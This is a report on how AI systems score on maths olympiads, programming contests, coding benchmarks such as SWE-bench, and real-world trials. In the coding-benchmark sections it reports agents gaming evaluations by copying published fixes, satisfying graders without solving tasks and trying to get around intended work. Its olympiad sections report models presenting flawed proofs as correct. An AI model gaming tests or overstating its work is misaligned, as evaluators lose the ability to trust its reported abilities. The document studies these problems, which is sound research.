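Comparing the results question by question would be a more sensitive check, but developers would have to publish their models' individual answers.

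## Olympiad and programming contest results

Developers can train on public tests such as GPQA-Diamond, and outsiders can't inspect most of FrontierMath. A mathematical olympiad avoids both weaknesses. The organisers write new problems and keep them secret until a fixed date, so a model released earlier can't have trained on them. They then publish the problems, so anyone can repeat the test. Hundreds of strong students take the same exam, which provides a human baseline. But the contest rules apply only to the students. A company that tries the problems can decide how long its system runs, how much computation it uses, how many attempts it makes and who grades the result.

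*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests models on problems from such contests within hours or days of their release. To estimate how much older problems inflate scores, the team compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using students' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on the 2024 exam, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest. New contests can still contain problems similar to ones already online, as the team found for eight of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, mostly the easier ones.

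### Full proofs on the 2025 US olympiad

The AIME requires only numerical answers. Students who do well on it can qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six harder problems, each worth seven points, and requires full proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing reasoning models on the March 2025 exam within hours of its release. They eventually tested 11 models, with four attempts at each problem.

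The four judges had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two judges independently marked each proof. The olympiad doesn't publish its marking scheme, so the researchers wrote their own. The judges didn't know which model had written the first proofs they marked, but the researchers later added five models whose identities they could not fully hide.

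The researchers also asked AI models to grade the same proofs, using the marking scheme and a correct solution. The table gives average totals out of 42 for eight of the models that wrote the proofs. The human judges gave the other three between 1.2 and 2.0.

| Model | Human judges | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
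| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The same models did far better on the AIME, which grades only the final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME but 25% on the olympiad. The original DeepSeek-R1 solved about three-quarters of the AIME problems but earned 5% of the olympiad's points. Part of the gap exists because the olympiad problems are harder, not only because they require proofs.

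The mistakes suggest that training on checkable final answers also contributed. On one problem, QwQ correctly found that every even number was a solution, then gave only 2 as its answer. Other models treated a pattern in a few small cases as a proof, or called a crucial step "trivial" and skipped it. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges could not find. The models also almost always presented their solutions as correct, whereas students usually know when they have failed to solve a problem. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it had no rigorous solution.

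Petrov and colleagues concluded that substantial advances would be necessary before models could write olympiad proofs. Two companies announced such results four months later.

### Two gold-level scores and two sets of graders

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six proof problems worth seven points each, which students attempt in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In 2024 Google's system reached a silver-medal score but took two to three days. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 points, with full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* reported that 67 of the 630 students won gold. Five students had perfect scores, according to Himalaya Times (2025).

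Google had arranged its entry with the organisers, and the contest's coordinators graded its proofs. Dawn (2025) carried a statement from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. OpenAI had not officially entered. It chose three former IMO medallists, who each graded every proof independently.

The two companies also disagreed about when to announce. The Express Tribune reported that the organisers had asked the companies whose results they certified to wait until July 28. OpenAI announced its score on July 19, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. In a post that Willison reproduced, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the IMO's board had asked all AI laboratories to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim, and that Google now had permission to publish. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that the company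 had spoken to a board member beforehand and had waited until after the award ceremony, as that person asked. One of the contest's coordinators nevertheless wrote that colleagues generally found the early announcement rude.

The timing has no bearing on whether the proofs were right, but the choice of graders might. Both results scored 35, exactly the cutoff for gold, so losing one point would have made either a silver. OpenAI picked its own graders, and they didn't have the official marking scheme. But the company put the proofs online, where anyone could look for gaps. A forum thread opened on the day of the announcement, *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025), links to them. Google's score is better supported, but there is little reason to doubt OpenAI's.

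Official grading shows only whether the proofs are correct. Google said its model worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limit, but Dolinar cautioned that the organisers could not check how much computing power a company used or whether people had helped. Neither company disclosed how much computation it used.

### What public models scored on the same problems

Customers couldn't use OpenAI's experimental model, so Balunovic and colleagues tested publicly available models. Each model wrote 32 proofs for every problem and compared them in a knockout tournament to choose one. Human judges then graded the winners. The team repeated the procedure four times and averaged the results.

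Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models released before the contest, with 13.3 points out of 42, followed by o3 (7.0), o4-mini (6.0), Grok 4 (5.0) and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 (2.9). GPT-5, which came out after the contest, scored 16.0, short of the 19 points needed for bronze. One judge who looked at a sample of the unselected proofs estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without choosing among 32 proofs.

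Better harnesses could get more out of the same generation of models. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Huang and Yang, who reached the gold level in 2025 by having publicly available models repeatedly check and revise their proofs. The lead of the companies' secret models therefore did not account for the whole gap between 13 points and 35.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold-level results were less surprising than they seemed. Its author had written in March that models such as o3-mini already had much of what they needed to solve several USAMO problems, and that small improvements might be enough. That prediction held up better than the pessimistic conclusion of "Proof or Bluff?", although o3-mini had the lowest score of all 11 models in that study. The study's low scores were accurate, but they were a poor basis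 for predicting how quickly models would improve.

### Twelve of twelve at the 2025 programming finals

Programming contests need no expert graders, because a program runs each submission against hidden test cases and accepts or rejects it. At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer and have five hours to solve 12 problems.

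At the finals in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. Google's system solved 10. OpenAI competed in an official AI track with the same problems, time limit and tests as the students. Its system solved 11 problems on the first submission and needed nine submissions for the hardest.

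Students may also resubmit after a rejection, so those nine tries don't make the score a pass@k result. A rejected program adds penalty time, which only breaks ties between teams that have solved the same number of problems. The comparison is less equal in computing power, and OpenAI did not disclose how much it used.

OpenAI's GPT-5, which was already on sale, produced correct programs for 11 problems. An unreleased OpenAI reasoning model solved the last one and chose which programs to submit. Customers therefore had access to most of the ability behind this result, which was not true of the company's olympiad score two months earlier.

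Hidden tests also make later claims easier to check. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5.6 scored the maximum 600 points on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, the main programming contest for school students. Codeforces graded the programs.

### The perfect scores of 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 42 out of 42 at that year's IMO in Shanghai. Only seven of the 666 students had done the same, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026).

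Xiaohongshu, a social media company also known as RedNote, said it received the problems after the students' exam and submitted its model's solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. It said the model, a test version called dots-note-3.0, worked within a set time and without human help. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the company promised to release the model openly but gave no date. AFP did not say who graded Huawei's system, Celia, so that score has weaker public support.

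Several other groups tried the same six problems:

| System | Score out of 42 | Who graded |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu, dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company |
| Huawei, Celia | 42 | Not stated |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra | 30 | Official IMO graders |
| Claude Fable 5, tested by AutoFyn's developers | 42 | Another AI model, with review by three past medallists |
| GLM 5.2, same test, two harnesses | 20.7 and 32.0 | As above |
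| DeepSeek V4 Flash, tested by Cline | 30 | Graders who did not know which model wrote the proof |

NVIDIA's entry is the best documented. Moshkov and colleagues, who built it, published its proofs, code and compute use. The system started with 384 attempts at each problem. Two specialised versions of the model judged each proof 16 times in all, and the system accepted a proof only if every verdict was favourable. Otherwise it revised the most promising proofs and tried again, for up to eight rounds. It received full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, finishing one point above the gold cutoff of 29.

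The system wrote and discarded far more drafts than a student does. The run used about 4,800 processor-hours, equal to one processor working for 200 days, and generated 2.3 billion tokens. By spreading the work over many processors, the system found all its submitted proofs within 100 minutes. It had the same time limit as the students, but the limit restricted it far less. The many attempts don't invalidate the score, because the system had to submit one proof per problem without being told whether the proof was correct.

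The entry also tested AI graders. The system's own checker and a separate panel of models both estimated its score at about 32, two points above the official result. They were far more accurate than o3-mini was in 2025, when it gave 19.5 points to work that had earned 0.9. But the checker and the panel both gave too much credit on the two problems that the system had failed to solve, so adding more AI graders might not correct this error.

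### Outside tests and the end of contest benchmarks

The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives results on the 2026 problems for five models whose training cutoffs came before the contest. A solution earned full marks only if the argument was complete, and none if an essential step lacked a proof. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem, both in AutoFyn, a harness built by the researchers, and in its own developer's coding agent. Switching from the developer's agent to AutoFyn raised GLM 5.2's score by 11.3 points, enough to change its medal, but GPT-5.6 Sol's by only 2.0. The researchers have an interest in their own harness, and small gains on a six-problem paper could be luck. The weaker models failed the third problem in all 18 runs with the two agents.

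Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote on LinkedIn that all of them scored 42. AFP's account doesn't explain how he graded the proofs, so this is much weaker evidence than the AutoFyn test. If a system writes its proof in a formal language, a computer can check it, which removes doubt about the grading. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* used formal versions of the six problems and reports that its agent solved all of them, both with GPT-5.6 and with the open-weight Kimi K3.

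The price also fell sharply. Cline, which makes a coding agent, reported in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points for 12 cents, about 140 times less than Claude Fable 5 cost. A year earlier, one GPT-5 run in the MathArena test had cost about $54 and scored 16 points. The exams and methods differed, and Cline's figure comes from a single set of answers, but this is unlikely to explain a price more than 400 times lower.

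Contests can no longer distinguish between the best models. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report that MathArena has retired all its contest tests because of high scores and concerns about contamination. These included the 2025 Putnam and Miklós Schweitzer, two university contests whose official juries had graded the models' proofs. MathArena now takes its questions from recent research papers.

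One of the new tests measures the bluffing that Petrov and colleagues observed. It asks models to prove statements that a recent paper has shown to be false. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 answers. It identified the statement as false in 77 answers and said it could not prove the statement in the other 91. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on MathArena, sometimes claimed to have proved a false statement. A system that always declined to give a proof would score at least as high as every open-weight model.

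## Coding benchmarks and their audits

Contest problems require short new programs, but much of a programmer's job is changing large existing ones. SWE-bench, the benchmark on which Devin scored 13.86%, tests that kind of work. Developers came to rely on an improved version, SWE-bench Verified, for their claims about AI programmers. In 2026 OpenAI, which had helped make that version, advised developers to stop using it, and a few months later withdrew its support for the replacement too.

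### How SWE-bench works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept accepted pull requests that fixed a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

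In each task, a model gets the text of an issue, such as a bug report, and the project's code from before the issue was fixed. The average issue has 195 words and the average project 438,000 lines of code. The model has to produce a patch, a list of changes to the code, without seeing the tests. A program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, shows whether the patch solves the problem. The second group, which passed both before and after the human fix, shows whether the patch breaks anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

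This makes grading cheap and consistent. But programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not every fix that might work.

### The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI suspected that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a user reports that a setting has no effect, but the hidden test requires the program to print an exact warning that isn't in the user's report.

For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them found a serious fault. The developers thought that the tests might reject valid solutions in 61.1% of tasks and that the description was too vague in 38.3%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. It then made a set of 500 from the rest, including as many of the longer tasks as it could and choosing the others at random.

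GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new tasks were easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so OpenAI had probably removed many impossible tasks. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 remaining tasks and more than an hour for only 45. OpenAI also warned that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, since the code was public.

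### The audit of February 2026

The best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.9% in 2025 but rose only to 80.9% over the next six months. To find out whether the models or the test were holding scores back, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

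The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that demanded details a correct solution didn't need. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of code so that it takes account of Python's type hints. The test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail.

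In 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked for things the description left out. One task comes from a pull request that fixed three problems in a mathematical function. The tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one, so models often fixed that one and failed because of the other two.

The faults affect 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%), or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If nobody could fairly solve those 82, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the record of 80.9% was already within 3 points of it. A single score on 500 tasks has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the benchmark could hardly have shown any further improvement. The other 362 tasks must be solvable, since o3 solved them consistently, but OpenAI did not check whether their tests were too lenient.

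OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. It had GPT-5 question each model about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out memorized details. Each model could reproduce the original fix for at least some tasks. Gemini gave the fix and details of the description word for word when prompted with only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model had memorized.

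A model that has memorized the original fix can pass even an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, equal to 6.2 points on the benchmark. One of these tasks requires a new "edit_only" setting, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that the real project had added a setting with that name at about that time.

Scores have since passed the supposed limit. In an archived table by Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, the 17th-ranked system scores 85.6%. Some systems must therefore be passing tasks that OpenAI called flawed. They may have memorized the fixes, or they may guess what a test requires from the style of the surrounding code, but it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

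### What project maintainers would accept

A patch can also pass the tests but be poor work. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches that had all passed the automated tests. The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench, and the patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written a patch.

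The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had already accepted them all. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% itself, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80% because only 47 human patches were reviewed.

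METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or failed to solve the problem, which the tests should have caught. GPT-5's code was noticeably worse in style than the Claude models' code.

METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit on what models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompts might fix many of the complaints about style. The study used one harness, and the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers were judging old issues without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human patches. METR also found that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than the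 automated scores, but it calls this weak evidence because the result depends on which models are included.

METR and OpenAI measured different things when they checked whether the tests reject good work, so their figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, and found that 59.4% had serious faults that made their tests or descriptions unfair. METR showed its maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they would have accepted a patch for only one issue (3.7%). METR's rate can be low even if many tests are unfair, because a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong, or too badly written for a maintainer to accept.

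METR's sample was also small and not random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%, so the 3.7% is weak evidence that the tests are fair. OpenAI's 59.4% doesn't mean that most failed patches should have passed.

### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The benchmark excludes very small repairs, so the average solution changes 107 lines in four files. People also rewrote each task description and added a list of requirements, such as the names used in the tests. Without the added information, GPT-5's score dropped from 25.9% to 8.4%.

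To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues divided the tasks into three sets. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. The researchers expected these licences to discourage companies from training on the tasks, though they can't prevent it. Another 858 tasks form a held-out set. The remaining 276 come from start-ups' private code, and the best model in 2025 solved only 17.8% of them.

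Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, partly because the test conditions changed. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at medium reasoning effort, with at most 50 steps and $2 per task. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under those limits and 42.7% on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, which allowed 250 steps and set no limit on cost. The best model on that leaderboard scored 43.7%. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5's score of 80.3% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Comparing that score with 43.7% gives a fairer estimate of the improvement, about 37 points instead of 57, which is still large.

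OpenAI published an audit of the public tasks on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who checked their findings judged 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249, or 34.1% of the benchmark, to be broken. OpenAI put the true share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

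Many of the faults had also appeared in Verified, even though Scale AI had added the requirements to prevent them. Some tests were too strict. Some descriptions left out things that the tests checked, and others were misleading. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions call for one space but the hidden test requires two. The audit also found tests that checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

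### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score much above 70%. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones by the lower count, or 105 of the 249 by the higher count.

Tests that check too little explain some of this, because they make a task easier to pass. OpenAI's agents found this fault in 4.1% of the tasks (about 30), and it was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% (about 69). Neither figure is large enough to explain the score, so Fable 5 must have passed some tasks that had other faults.

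Verified has the same weakness. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that 28.5% of a sample of 49 tasks had tests that would accept an incorrect patch. Among tasks of similar difficulty, models scored about 14 points higher on those with weak tests. The sample is small, and tasks with weak tests may also be easier in ways that the difficulty ratings don't capture.

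Remembering a fix can help a model pass a test that is too strict, as it did on Verified. OpenAI's check found less contamination on Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But an agent with access to the internet or to a project's later history can look up the fix instead. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped Pro from its coding index in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied published solutions.

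In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how much access to known fixes raises scores. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding agent and its own model, Composer. Without access to the known fixes, Claude Opus 4.8's score on Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, but its own model had the largest drop, which makes the result more believable. Opus 4.8's corrected score is also about what one would expect from a very good model if 27% to 34% of the tasks were broken.

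An agent that copies a fix might still have been able to write one. Scale AI later examined 351 tasks that a leading model had passed with copied solutions. When Scale AI blocked access to GitHub, the model still passed 237 of them. The 114 lost passes amount to nearly 16 points on the benchmark, similar to the drop that Jain found for Opus 4.8.

US government testers at CAISI reported in late 2025 that agents in their evaluations had sometimes reached answers or satisfied automatic graders without solving the task. Agents seldom succeeded at this on most of the benchmarks, but they tried much more often. Evaluators can prevent some of this. For instance, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, its agents have no network access and can't see changes made to the code after the issue was reported.

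### The repaired version and scores near 100%

Scale AI and Reflection AI published a repaired set of the public tasks in autumn 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. This is about twice OpenAI's estimate, mainly because it includes 228 tasks where the only specific repair was to the grading set-up or the description of the software environment. The other 252 are close in number to the 249 that OpenAI's engineers called broken, though the two groups may not contain the same tasks.

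The team repaired descriptions but almost never changed a hidden test, since weakening a test to match a description would alter what it measures. After the main review, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human solution, tried to solve each repaired task using only the new description. The team kept the repair only if that engineer's code passed the tests. It removed 89 tasks that could not be repaired satisfactorily, which left 642.

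All the systems below worked without internet access, and a program graded their patches on a clean copy of the project. The last column covers 51 especially hard tasks.

| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
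| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

These results suggest that faults in the test caused most of the best models' remaining failures. One task asks an agent to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but agents that followed the original instructions reported "Sample.app". None of the systems had solved the task. Once the instructions said to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems that the team compared solved it.

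The scores could still be inflated by memorization. The original fixes were public before the models came out, and blocking the internet during a test doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Scale AI also has an interest in defending its own benchmark, although it has released the tasks and the test procedure for others to check. Low scores on the hard tasks are partly a result of selection, because the team chose tasks that at least two of five model families had failed.

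The harness affected scores less here than in Epoch AI's tests on Verified. GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points across three harnesses and Kimi K3's by 1.7, though the score of Inkling, a weaker model, varied by 7.5. Token use varied more than scores did, and Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

### What developers report in late 2026

No single test has replaced SWE-bench. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the best model for software engineering to date" at its launch in September 2026. Its evidence included results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. The Next Web reported that Astra scored 57.9%, up from 37.3% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

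The lead over competitors is less certain. On DeepSWE, the test that Artificial Analysis chose to replace Pro, OpenAI reported 74.1% for Astra and 72.7% for Sol. Vellum, a company blog that reviewed the launch, pointed out that Meta had reported 75.4%. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and these differences are too small to show which model is better.

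Other developers still use Pro, with different precautions. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a scientific AI model, says the model's developers altered the test environment so that agents could not find the answers in the project's history. As a result, scores reported under the same benchmark name can differ widely. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a vendor's summary from September, lists record scores of 89.9% in developers' own reports, 61.5% on the public tasks in Scale AI's standard set-up and 51.5% on the private code.

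The last figure is the best evidence in that list that the models have really improved. Agents can't look up fixes to code that was never public, and models are unlikely to have seen it in training. The best score on these tasks was 17.8% a year earlier. Looser limits on steps and cost may explain part of the gain, as they did on the public tasks. Nobody has published an audit of the private tasks like OpenAI's audit of the public ones.

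Newer benchmarks are meant to correct particular weaknesses. *Senior SWE-Bench*, from Snorkel AI (2026), reports one score for passing the tests and another that also accounts for code quality, which METR's maintainers often complained about. In July, Claude Opus 5 passed the tests in 62.1% of single tries. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 much longer tasks, on which agents used an average of 27 million tokens per attempt. In June, the best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. Agents also tried to get around the intended work in 13.8% of attempts, despite several layers of checks against shortcuts.

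## Whether test scores carry over to real work

A benchmark gives the model a complete question and grades its answer. At work, a person has to decide what to tell the model, notice when it is wrong and turn its output into something useful. Several trials have measured how much difference this makes.

### The Oxford trial of medical chatbots

By the time chatbots were passing medical licensing questions, many people were already asking them about their own symptoms. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether such users benefit from the models' medical knowledge. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed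 on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Three randomly chosen groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use anything they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

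| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | at most about 48% | no significant difference from chatbot users |

The 48% is an estimate based on odds (successes divided by failures). Chatbot users named a relevant condition 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which corresponds to a success rate of about 48%. The chatbots didn't help people choose the right care, and people who used them were worse at working out what was wrong.

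In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added more later.

A larger loss came at the end, when users left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models typically suggested two or three conditions, and 34% of their suggestions were right. Of the conditions users listed, 39% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

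The models made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Ordinary tests did not predict these failures. The models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

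The participants were imagining an illness and used models from 2024. Newer models may lose less information if they ask better questions, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they do.

### Results with clinicians

Doctors don't necessarily benefit more from a chatbot than the public does. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than both groups.

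A study with real patients had a more favourable result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that checked their notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI helped run the study, which found no significant difference in how many patients later said they felt better. Still, it suggests that how people use a model matters a great deal. Here a trained clinician supplied the information, and the tool did not need to be good at asking questions.

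### Legal research tools

GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but that did not make AI legal research dependable. Legal software companies promised to stop AI from inventing cases with tools that first search a legal database and then write an answer from the results. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested AI legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The tools did better than GPT-4 but fell far short of their advertising. The count included false statements of law and real citations that did not support the claim, not only invented cases.

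A later comparison, published by Vals AI in October 2025, was more favourable to AI. On 200 questions about American law, ChatGPT and three specialised legal products scored between 74% and 78% overall, while a group of lawyers scored 69%. The score combined accuracy with the quality of the sources and the usefulness of the answer, so it can't be compared directly with the 2024 error rates. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the test doesn't show whether their tools improved. The lawyers' result shows that AI error rates should be compared with lawyers' own, a baseline missing from the 2024 rates of 17% to 33%.

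### METR's trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each of the 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

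The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the model, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the model had little to add, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best.

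Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Fewer than half of the programmers had used it before, but those with prior experience slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. There is more reason to be cautious about applying the result to other settings, because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warn that AI may well save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

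### Why the second trial failed

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the original group's time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new group, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Neither result is statistically significant.

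METR doesn't trust these estimates, because by then many programmers refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

A trial can miss a large saving if programmers leave out just a few tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. If the programmer submits only the first ten, the trial will show no saving. With the eleventh included, AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. METR therefore thinks its new estimates are probably too low, and that programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. But the programmers'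 eagerness to use AI is weak evidence of how much it helps, since the original group wrongly believed it was saving them time.

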